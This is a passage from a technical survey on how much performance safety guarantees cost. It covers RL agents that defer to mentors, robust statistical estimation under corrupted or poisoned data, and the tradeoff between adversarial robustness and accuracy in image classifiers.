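*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the first gap. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible (this $L$ is unrelated to the one above). Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, but less and less often, and its performance approaches that of its best mentor.

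They proved that the agent is never the first to cause an event that a program of $K$ bits can detect, provided that $L\ge 2^{K+C}$ for some constant $C$, so if no mentor ever causes the event, neither does the agent. Each additional bit in $K$ doubles the required $L$, and also doubles their bound on the expected number of steps in which the safety rule hands over control. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, that bound is about $693L$, or 727 million steps for $K+C=20$. Because the bound is finite, the share of such steps still goes to zero.

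Final performance also suffers, because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the same rule may prevent the agent from achieving outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond any mentor's ability. More supervision by the same mentors would not recover that loss, although more capable mentors might.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that in each round either abstains, for a payoff of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's payoff is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation.

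If every input is far from the familiar one, the agent cannot learn safely. With $L=1$, 1,000 rounds and inputs at a distance of 1,000, the policy might gain 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round. A single trial loses 999 if the policy is bad, and never trying it forgoes a total of 1,000 if the policy is good. Liaw and Plaut used this example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that goes to zero when the inputs move further away as $T$ grows.

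However, when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm achieves this without help. It acts only near the familiar situation, and not even there if the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. For longer runs, it widens this region. The loss grows exponentially with the number of features, so the result is mainly useful when there are few.

### What depends on the class of worlds

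An agent that must avoid irreversible mistakes cannot learn everything it needs from its own trial and error. This is true even when it considers only two possible worlds, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. As in the earlier game with a sure payoff and a gamble, the agent must either take a safe action that earns less, if it has one, or ask someone who knows which world it is in.

The agent has to keep trying everything forever because the class of environments is so large. The proof uses a world in which the fourth pull of the lever brings endless reward, another in which the fifth does, and so on. If a developer excludes worlds where a lever first brings reward after a thousand failures, the agent no longer has to keep pulling it. This doesn't reduce safety, because optimality in every computable environment is a performance requirement. The agent loses reward only if one of the excluded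 worlds turns out to be real.

An agent also no longer needs constant supervision if the developer assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a smaller class, but this assumption is riskier. If the policy lies outside that class, the bound on the probability of catastrophe no longer applies. For example, an experienced surgeon's judgement may not fit any set of rules simple enough to learn from a modest number of questions. An agent trained by that surgeon would have to keep asking questions or accept a risk that none of these theorems limits.

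## How much accuracy must an estimator lose to tolerate corrupted data?

An agent that learns from a mentor's recorded choices depends on those records being accurate. But equipment fails, people mistype numbers, and an attacker may add false examples to a training set, which researchers call data poisoning. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. The safety guarantee here is a limit on the estimator's error when some of its data are false. The next section covers changes to the inputs of a system that has already been trained.

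In the simplest case, an estimator uses $n$ independent measurements of an unknown number $\theta$, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The mean of the measurements has a variance of $1/n$, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimator. For large $n$, the median has a variance of about $\pi/(2n)$. An estimator's efficiency is the lowest possible variance divided by its own, so the median's efficiency is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. The median therefore needs about 1,571 clean measurements to be as accurate as the mean is with 1,000.

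The median's advantage over the mean is its higher breakdown point, the smallest fraction of false data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One false number among a million can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. The median's is 50%, because the median stays within the range of the genuine measurements as long as they are the majority.

### Robust estimators that lose little on clean data

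The loss of 36% belongs to the median and not to robustness in general. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed choosing the value $T$ that minimises $\sum_i\rho(x_i-T)$, where

$$\rho(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12t^2 & |t|\le k\\ k|t|-\tfrac12k^2 & |t|>k.\end{cases}$$

Minimizing the sum of squared distances to the measurements gives the mean, and minimizing the sum of absolute distances gives the median. Huber's estimator treats nearby measurements as the mean does but limits the influence of distant ones. The last column of the table is calculated for unlimited data, so it excludes random error.

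| Estimator | Efficiency on clean data | Breakdown point | Largest error with 1% false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 0% | unlimited |
| Huber, $k=2$ | 99% | 50% | 0.021 |
| Huber, $k=1.345$ | 95% | 50% | 0.017 |
| Median | 64% | 50% | 0.013 |

A laboratory can therefore get the highest possible breakdown point with an estimator that loses 1% of its efficiency. The table still shows a tradeoff, because false data affect the more efficient estimators more. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar worked out which estimators of this general type give the best combinations of variance and bias.

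Regression, which fits a line or plane to data, is harder to protect because a false data point can have an extreme input as well as an extreme output. According to Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006), 50% is also the highest possible breakdown point for regression methods whose answers adjust consistently when the data are rescaled or shifted. The first such method to reach 50% had zero efficiency because its error shrank like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. The later S-estimators restored the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but Ola Hössjer proved in 1992 that none of them combines a high breakdown point with high efficiency.

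That theorem is correct, but it covers only S-estimators. *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (Yohai, 1987) had already introduced the MM-estimator, which is not an S-estimator and works in three stages. It first fits the data with a very robust but possibly inefficient method. It then measures the typical size of the residuals, the distances between the data and the fit. Finally, it fits the data again, giving less weight to points with large residuals.

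A common weight is $(1-(x/k)^2)^2$, where $x$ is a point's residual divided by the typical residual size. Points with residuals beyond $k$ get no weight. *psi functions*, a guide to statistical software, gives $k=1.548$ for a breakdown point of 50% in the first stage and $k=4.685$ for 95% efficiency in the last. An S-estimator must use one constant for both. With the larger constant, a point with twice the typical residual keeps 67% of its weight.

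In *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, Gervini and Yohai (2002) eliminated the remaining 5% loss of efficiency in the limit of large samples. A rule that discards every residual above 2.5 standard deviations discards 1.2% of clean, normally distributed data, however large the sample. Their method compares the share of large residuals with the share that a normal distribution would produce, and discards only the excess. On clean data, the excess shrinks to zero and the efficiency approaches 100%, while the breakdown point stays at 50%.

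This doesn't add much bias. With 10% false data, all placed at the worst single point, the largest bias is 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 for the inefficient estimator that the method starts from and 0.95 for an older one with 95% efficiency. The breakdown point is therefore a weak guarantee, since an estimate that is nowhere near breaking down can still be off by most of a standard deviation.

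### The error that remains with unlimited data

A stronger guarantee limits the size of the error. Statisticians usually study it in Huber's contamination model, where each measurement comes from

$$(1-\varepsilon)P_\theta+\varepsilon Q.$$

$P_\theta$ is the true distribution, $Q$ is any distribution an opponent likes, and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination.

If two distributions are close enough, the opponent can make them look identical. Suppose they have densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the total variation distance between them is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. When the true density is $p_1$, the opponent adds false data wherever $p_2$ is larger, in proportion to the difference, and does the reverse when the true density is $p_2$. Either way, the estimator receives data with density $(1-\varepsilon)\max(p_1,p_2)$. The false data make up a share of $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}=\varepsilon$,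 which is exactly what the model allows. Because the data have the same density in both cases, any estimator's error in one of them is at least half the distance between the two values of $\theta$.

For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means $\Delta$ apart, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(\Delta/2)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this distance must equal 0.0101, which gives $\Delta\approx0.0253$. Every estimator therefore has a worst-case error of at least 0.0127, however much data it has. The median's largest error in the table equals this bound, so the bound is tight. The mean of about 6,200 clean measurements has a typical random error of the same size, so beyond roughly that many measurements, removing false data helps more than collecting new data.

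Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) proved a general version of this bound in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* and called the resulting error "the price of robustness". It would be misleading to read that phrase as meaning that the guarantee reduces accuracy.

The corrupted data cause this error, and an estimator without the guarantee can do far worse on the same data. The loss due to the guarantee itself is the accuracy that a robust estimator loses when the data are clean.

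For $d$ unknown quantities at once, that cost is at most a constant factor. Chen and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable squared error is of order

$$\max\left\{\frac dn,\;\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

Tukey's median, which extends the median to several dimensions, achieves this rate without knowing $\varepsilon$. The first term is the ordinary error on clean data. With 100 quantities and 10,000 measurements, the two terms are equal at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so 1,000 false measurements would increase the error by at most a constant factor. Taking the median of each quantity separately tolerates only about 100.

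The unavoidable error is larger under weaker assumptions about the genuine data. Suppose we assume only that their variance is at most 1. In one case, every genuine measurement is 0. In another, 99% are 0 and 1% are 10, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. If an opponent in the first case sets 1% of the data to 10, the two cases look the same, so the error is at least 0.05 in one of them, four times the Gaussian figure. In general the error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, because an estimator cannot distinguish rare genuine extremes from false data.

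Restricting the opponent can remove the error floor. In mean-shift contamination, a false measurement has the wrong centre but the same random noise as a genuine one. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives an algorithm for Gaussian data that reaches any accuracy $a$, but the number of measurements it needs includes a term of $2^{O(1/a^2)}$, and no method avoids that exponential growth. If the constant in the exponent were 1, an accuracy of 0.1 would take about $10^{30}$ measurements, far too many to collect in practice.

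*High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies an opponent who can make genuine measurements go missing based on their values, but cannot add false ones. The error can then go to zero even if the opponent interferes with most of the sample. In both models the guarantee covers fewer kinds of corruption, so the error floor in Huber's model is not an artefact of the modelling. A developer who expects deliberate poisoning can't assume that an attacker will stay within these limits.

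### When computing power is limited

Computing Tukey's median requires examining the data from every direction and is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method. Until 2016, all known fast estimators had an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With 1% contamination and 10,000 quantities, that is an error of 1, compared with 0.01 for Tukey's median, ignoring constants. An algorithm published that year reduced the error to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, regardless of the number of quantities.

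Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, gave evidence that fast algorithms cannot remove the last factor. Their theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which can obtain only limited-precision averages of functions of the data. Most, but not all, known techniques are of this kind. To reach an error of order $\varepsilon$, such an algorithm's running time must grow faster than any polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

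In the proof, the opponent makes the data exactly Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that direction, the data's mean, mean square and means of several higher powers match a Gaussian's. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and each query gives useful information about very few of them.

The loss of accuracy is modest, however, since the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ is 2.1 at 1% contamination and 3.7 at one in a million. The theorem also assumes an opponent who can remove genuine data as well as add false data. If the opponent can only add data, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the lowest possible. For data with bounded variance, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gives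 an algorithm that achieves error of the optimal order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, takes little more time than reading the data.

For some other tasks, fast algorithms need much more data to tolerate corruption. To estimate how $d$ quantities vary together, to within a constant factor, a fast algorithm needs on the order of $d$ clean measurements, but the known fast algorithms need about $d^2$ if the data may be contaminated. For 1,000 quantities, that is a million measurements instead of a thousand, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms restricted to substantially fewer measurements need exponential time, even if the opponent can only add data. A developer who wants the guarantee has to collect the extra data even if all of it turns out to be genuine.

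*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) compares an exponential-time regression method that needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples with a polynomial-time one that needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. It describes the best tradeoff for fast algorithms as an open problem.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved a lower bound for deciding whether $d$ unknown means are all zero or lie at least a given distance from zero. It holds for every algorithm, even with unlimited computing power. On clean data, the task takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ measurements. If false data may disguise a nonzero mean, it takes on the order of $d$, even when the fraction of false data is only a hundredth of that distance. With 10,000 means, the requirement rises from about 100 measurements to about 10,000. Estimating the means takes on the order of $d$ measurements with or without contamination,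 so the same guarantee adds little to the data needed for that task.

### Not knowing how much of the data is false

The median doesn't require a value for $\varepsilon$, but many algorithms for high-dimensional data do. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) tests one such algorithm on data that were 10% corrupted, and underestimating $\varepsilon$ did much more harm than overestimating it. The average error was 0.086 with $\varepsilon$ set correctly to 10%, 0.42 with it set to 5%, and below 0.09 with values from 12% to 20%.

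A high guess is more expensive if the user also wants to know how accurate the estimate is. A 95% confidence interval is a range that contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%. With known contamination, the shortest possible interval has a width of order $1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, proved that if the user knows only that $\varepsilon$ is at most 5%, the best width is of order

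$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}.$$

The first term remains even if all the data are clean. Halving it takes $n^4$ measurements instead of $4n$.

To see why, take a million clean measurements with a true mean of 0. The user has to consider whether the mean is really 0.01 and 5% of the data are false. The false data could explain any difference from what a mean of 0.01 would produce, except a shortage of measurements more than 5.1 standard deviations above zero. Only about one clean measurement in 7 million falls that far above zero, so the interval almost always has to include 0.01 and, by symmetry, −0.01. That makes it at least 0.02 wide, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary interval. Ruling out a mean of 0.005 would require evidence from beyond 10.3 standard deviations, where only about one clean measurement in $10^{24}$ falls.

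Unlike the error floor, this loss occurs even on clean data, so the guarantee itself causes it. In practice, the loss is smaller than the formula suggests. For the same million measurements, an interval around the median that assumes 5% contamination is about 0.14 wide. Luo and Gao's interval, which adapts to the data, is about 0.9 wide and becomes the shorter one only with unrealistically large samples. The guarantee thus makes the interval 5 to 35 times as wide as the ordinary one.

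Work since 2025 has found similar losses of accuracy in other settings. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) proves that intervals for a proportion must also be wider if the contamination is unknown. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) finds the same when an opponent can shift measurements but not change their random noise. If the size of the noise is also unknown, no interval from $n$ measurements can be shorter than order $n^{-1/8}$, so halving that limit takes 256 times as much data.

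For $d$ quantities, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, proved that the best width has the same form, with $n/d$ in place of $n$. They also showed that a statistical-query algorithm that achieves a width of order $1/\sqrt m$ needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that takes about $d^{\,\Omega(m)}$ samples to obtain. Their own algorithm uses $d^{\,O(m)}$ samples and time. For the estimate alone, a fast algorithm can reach the optimal order of error without knowing $\varepsilon$.

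A developer can reduce this loss of accuracy by checking the data. If an audit of randomly chosen records showed that at most 1%, rather than 5%, were false, the interval around the median would shrink from 0.14 to about 0.03.

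## Must a classifier that resists adversarial inputs be less accurate?

Even a classifier trained on clean data can fail if someone later tampers with its inputs. Changing every pixel of a photo by an amount too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier confidently mistake a dog for a bird. Adversarial robustness is the ability to classify inputs correctly despite such changes.

Most of the theory assumes an adversary who may change an input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. In the $\ell_\infty$ version, no single number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In the $\ell_2$ version, $\varepsilon$ limits the ordinary straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The standard accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it gives the correct label $y$ for an unaltered input. Its robust accuracy is

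$$\Pr\bigl[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\bigr].$$

The accuracy lost to robustness is the difference in standard accuracy between the most accurate classifier possible and a robust one. A classifier's robust accuracy never exceeds its standard accuracy, because the unaltered input is one of the versions it has to get right, so the gap between the two does not measure this loss.

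### A tradeoff that more data cannot remove

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some kinds of data, a classifier that resists adversarial inputs must be less accurate. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

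With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who may change each feature by $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$ can move the mean of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always close to $+1$ or $-1$, so the adversary cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, whether or not the adversary changes the input.

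Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof relies on conflicts, which are inputs whose strong feature points to one label while the weak features look like those of the other. Without an adversary, a conflict arises only if the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. If the adversary reverses the weak features, a conflict arises whenever the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier cannot distinguish these two situations. If it follows the strong feature in a share $s$ of conflicts, it loses $0.05s$ of standard accuracy, and its robust accuracy is at most $0.95s$. Each point of standard accuracy it gives up therefore adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Making mistakes on inputs without a conflict would add much less robust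 accuracy for each point given up.

| Standard accuracy | Highest robust accuracy the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The argument doesn't use training data, so the limits apply even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. The limit in the last row is tight because a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it.

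A developer who wants the most robust classifier in this model loses only about 5 points of standard accuracy. The 19% figure applies to a developer who insists on 99% standard accuracy and wants robustness as well, so it exaggerates the tradeoff in general.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how strong the adversary is. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.015 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features keeps half its mean and is still right 93% of the time under attack. With 40,000 weak features, it would be right 99.9% of the time, and the tradeoff would almost disappear. Adding strong features would also reduce the loss. With three, each independently right 95% of the time, their majority vote would be right 99.3% of the time, and robustness would reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point.

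Ordinary training does not find the robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method trained in the ordinary way reaches standard accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training, which fits the classifier to the worst permitted alteration of each example, gives 95% on both.

They saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. With $\varepsilon=8/255$ of the brightness range, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.1$ did not lower standard accuracy, which was 99.4%, compared with 99.3% after ordinary training.

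### If the classes are far apart

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap because a normal distribution can produce any value, but photos of dogs and cats might not overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They proved that for such data there is a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against changes of up to $r$.

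The classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible input. If the adversary moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$, the altered picture is still within $r$ of a cat and more than $2r-r=r$ from every dog, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Its scores are distances divided by $r$. They are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near the data they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, here $1/r$.

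Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image collections, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Images | Usual attack radius $\varepsilon$ | Separation needed, $2\varepsilon$ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
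| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed from the last two. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image classification is "not intrinsic".

That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. The theorem requires the classes to be separated across every picture that could occur, and the measurements cover only the pictures in the collections, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. When inputs have many features, the separation within a sample can be much larger than the separation across all possible inputs. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above. Any two examples would almost certainly differ by a lot in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, by chance alone. The closest pair from different classes would be about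 4.4 apart, while robustness to changes of 0.06 needs a separation of only 0.12. The sample would pass the test by a factor of more than 30, even though the tradeoff has been proven for that distribution.

People are perhaps better evidence that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) points out that human vision is usually accurate and that small changes to a picture don't affect it. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, replying that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be highly accurate, but not that it can reach the highest accuracy possible for a machine.

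Yang and colleagues make a better case that existing training methods are partly responsible for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of the test pictures. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. These gaps show that the network generalised poorly, which is a different problem from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. On SVHN, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With one robust training method, this raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the original network cannot have been on the Pareto frontier.

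### What other tradeoff theorems assume

That training method was TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but some permitted change to the input would alter its answer. TRADES trains a network to keep a weighted combination of the two terms low, and the developer chooses the weight. The identity cannot by itself establish a tradeoff, because it holds for every classifier and every distribution, including any for which both terms are zero.

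Zhang and colleagues give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches every $\varepsilon$. The most accurate classifier labels every input correctly, so its standard error is 0%. But every input is within $\varepsilon$ of one with the other label, so this classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier can have a lower robust error. The example assumes that the classes touch and that the adversary can always reach the other class. The permitted changes can therefore alter the true label, and it is debatable whether a classifier should resist such changes at all.

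Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, calculated the exact tradeoff for two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the same spread in every direction and an $\ell_2$ adversary. A share $\pi$ of the inputs is positive. With a standard deviation of 1, the best robust classifier answers "positive" when

$$x^\top\mu\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right)\;\ge\;\frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

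Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the most accurate ordinary classifier. In effect, the adversary moves each mean toward the other by $\varepsilon$. The input then carries less evidence about its class, so the classifier should rely more on which class is more common.

If the classes are equally common, the right side is zero, and the same classifier is best on both measures. Robustness then costs nothing. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the other case with $\|\mu\|=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\pi=0.2$. Their formulas give these accuracies:

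| Share of positives | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Best on both measures | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 20% | Most accurate | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| 20% | Most robust | 86.3% | 81.4% |

With unequal classes, a developer has to give up 2.5 points of standard accuracy to gain 2.2 points of robust accuracy. More data, more computing power or a larger network would not change this. The gain is small, though. A classifier that always answers "negative" is right 80% of the time, whatever the adversary does.

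These results, like the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, depend on overlapping classes. Dobriban and colleagues note that cutting off the tails of the normal distributions to separate the classes would cause a large test error.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, assumes much less about the data. For any distribution and any classifier,

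$$\text{standard error}+\text{robust error}\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{some permitted change alters the answer}].$$

Suppose that an adversary can change the answers of every classifier with a standard error below 2% on 40% of inputs. Each of these classifiers then has a robust error of at least 38%, so a developer who wants a lower robust error has to accept a standard error of at least 2%. The result is general because it assumes the part that is hard to prove, which is that all the accurate classifiers for a given task are this easy to manipulate.

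Bahmani does this for some regression problems, where the aim is to predict a number. If the number is a weighted sum of $d$ uncorrelated features plus a little noise, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can defeat every accurate predictor once $\varepsilon$ is much larger than order $1/\sqrt d$. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the changes that reverse the weak features are also of order $1/\sqrt d$. In both cases, the adversary succeeds by slightly changing each of very many features.

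If the adversary is weak enough, the loss of accuracy is limited. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied how far robustness moves the boundary between two classes away from its most accurate position. If the range of possible classifiers is rich enough, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's power, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the original boundary is regular enough. Reducing the adversary's power by a factor of 100 therefore lowers the limit by a factor of at least 10. Tradeoffs found earlier for simple families of classifiers may thus be due to the limitations of those families rather than the task. The number of extra errors caused by moving the boundary also depends on how many inputs lie near it.

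### When robustness costs data instead of accuracy

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner may need many more examples to find it. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions for which a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Prach and Lampert report that learning one that resists an $\ell_\infty$ adversary requires a number of examples that grows like $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. With unlimited data, a learner can achieve both accuracy and robustness in this setting, so the only drawback of requiring robustness is the extra data.

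Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, found that learning a robust classifier can still take more examples than learning an ordinary one, even when the classes are separated. They studied classes that a straight boundary can separate with a margin just large enough to withstand the adversary's changes. A standard method trained on $n$ examples reaches an ordinary error of order $1/n$, but every learning method has a robust error of at least order $d/n$ on some problem of this kind, where $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 features, a learner may need on the order of 1,000 times as many examples to make its robust error as low as the ordinary error.

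If the classes are further apart than the adversary requires, by a margin $m$ on each side, an algorithm of Bhattacharjee and colleagues achieves a robust error of order $D^2/(m^2n)$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs and $n$ is the number of examples. This error no longer depends on the number of features. With $m$ equal to a tenth of $D$, about 10,000 examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, ignoring constants. The extra data needed for zero constraint violation in reinforcement learning also shrank as the square of the available margin grew.

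Without a simple boundary, robust learning can require an impractical amount of data. Prach and Lampert construct inputs with many large features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features. The tiny feature has the same sign as the label, so an ordinary learner can classify every input correctly by reading that sign. An adversary can erase the tiny feature, so a robust learner has to memorise the label for each combination of large features.

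For a million training examples, their construction uses 26 large features, which have 67 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and the learner can only guess for the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average. Yet the classes are far apart, and a classifier that scores 100% on both measures exists. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to this problem but is of no practical use here, because nobody can learn the classifier it describes.

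Real images are less extreme. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured the share of test images for which they could prove that no small $\ell_2$ change would produce a wrong answer. Each doubling of the data raised that share by about 5 percentage points. More computing time with the same data had much less effect.

### How large the gap is now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 had a standard accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The model's developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model had a standard accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%.

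The robust figures may be too high, because a better attack could cause more errors. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 75.3% under the standard attacks, and a different attack lowered that to 73.1%.

The gap between a classifier's standard and robust accuracy reflects how much damage the adversary can do. In the balanced example of Dobriban and colleagues, the same classifier is the best possible on both measures, yet its robust accuracy is 15 points lower than its standard accuracy. The 20-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore does not measure how much accuracy a classifier gives up to become robust.

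*VanillaBench* (2026) makes a more relevant comparison by using an ordinary classifier as its reference. This classifier is 99.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, 5.8 points above the leaderboard's best robust model. Differences in network design could explain part of that gap, so *VanillaBench* also compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, and it still finds a substantial loss of standard accuracy. The exception is CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, where some robust models are about as accurate as the reference.

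Even this comparison measures only the methods that people have tried, and nobody has proved a lower bound on the loss of accuracy for CIFAR-10. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues reported robust CIFAR-10 accuracy well below the 92.2% that their ordinary network reached on unaltered images. The best robust model now exceeds 92.2% on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy is more than 30 points higher than theirs, even though the leaderboard uses stronger attacks.

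According to Prach and Lampert, the research behind the leading model concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take much more computation than training recent large language models. That would be a large practical obstacle, but it would not show that the final classifier has to be less accurate.

### Which information the adversary can change

An accurate classifier is vulnerable when it relies on useful features that the adversary can change, and real images contain such features. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most. The remaining directions contained only about 2% of the variation, too little to be of much use under attack, but an ordinary network trained on them still classified about 85% of test images correctly.

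This does not settle whether robustness must lower accuracy, because the more visible parts of an image may contain the same information. The tradeoff is unavoidable when the adversary can change information that is available nowhere else. This happens in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where only the weak features reveal the label in the 5% of cases that the strong feature gets wrong. A robust classifier has to get those cases wrong however much data it has. In the codebook example, the tiny feature adds nothing to the large ones, so erasing it only makes learning harder.

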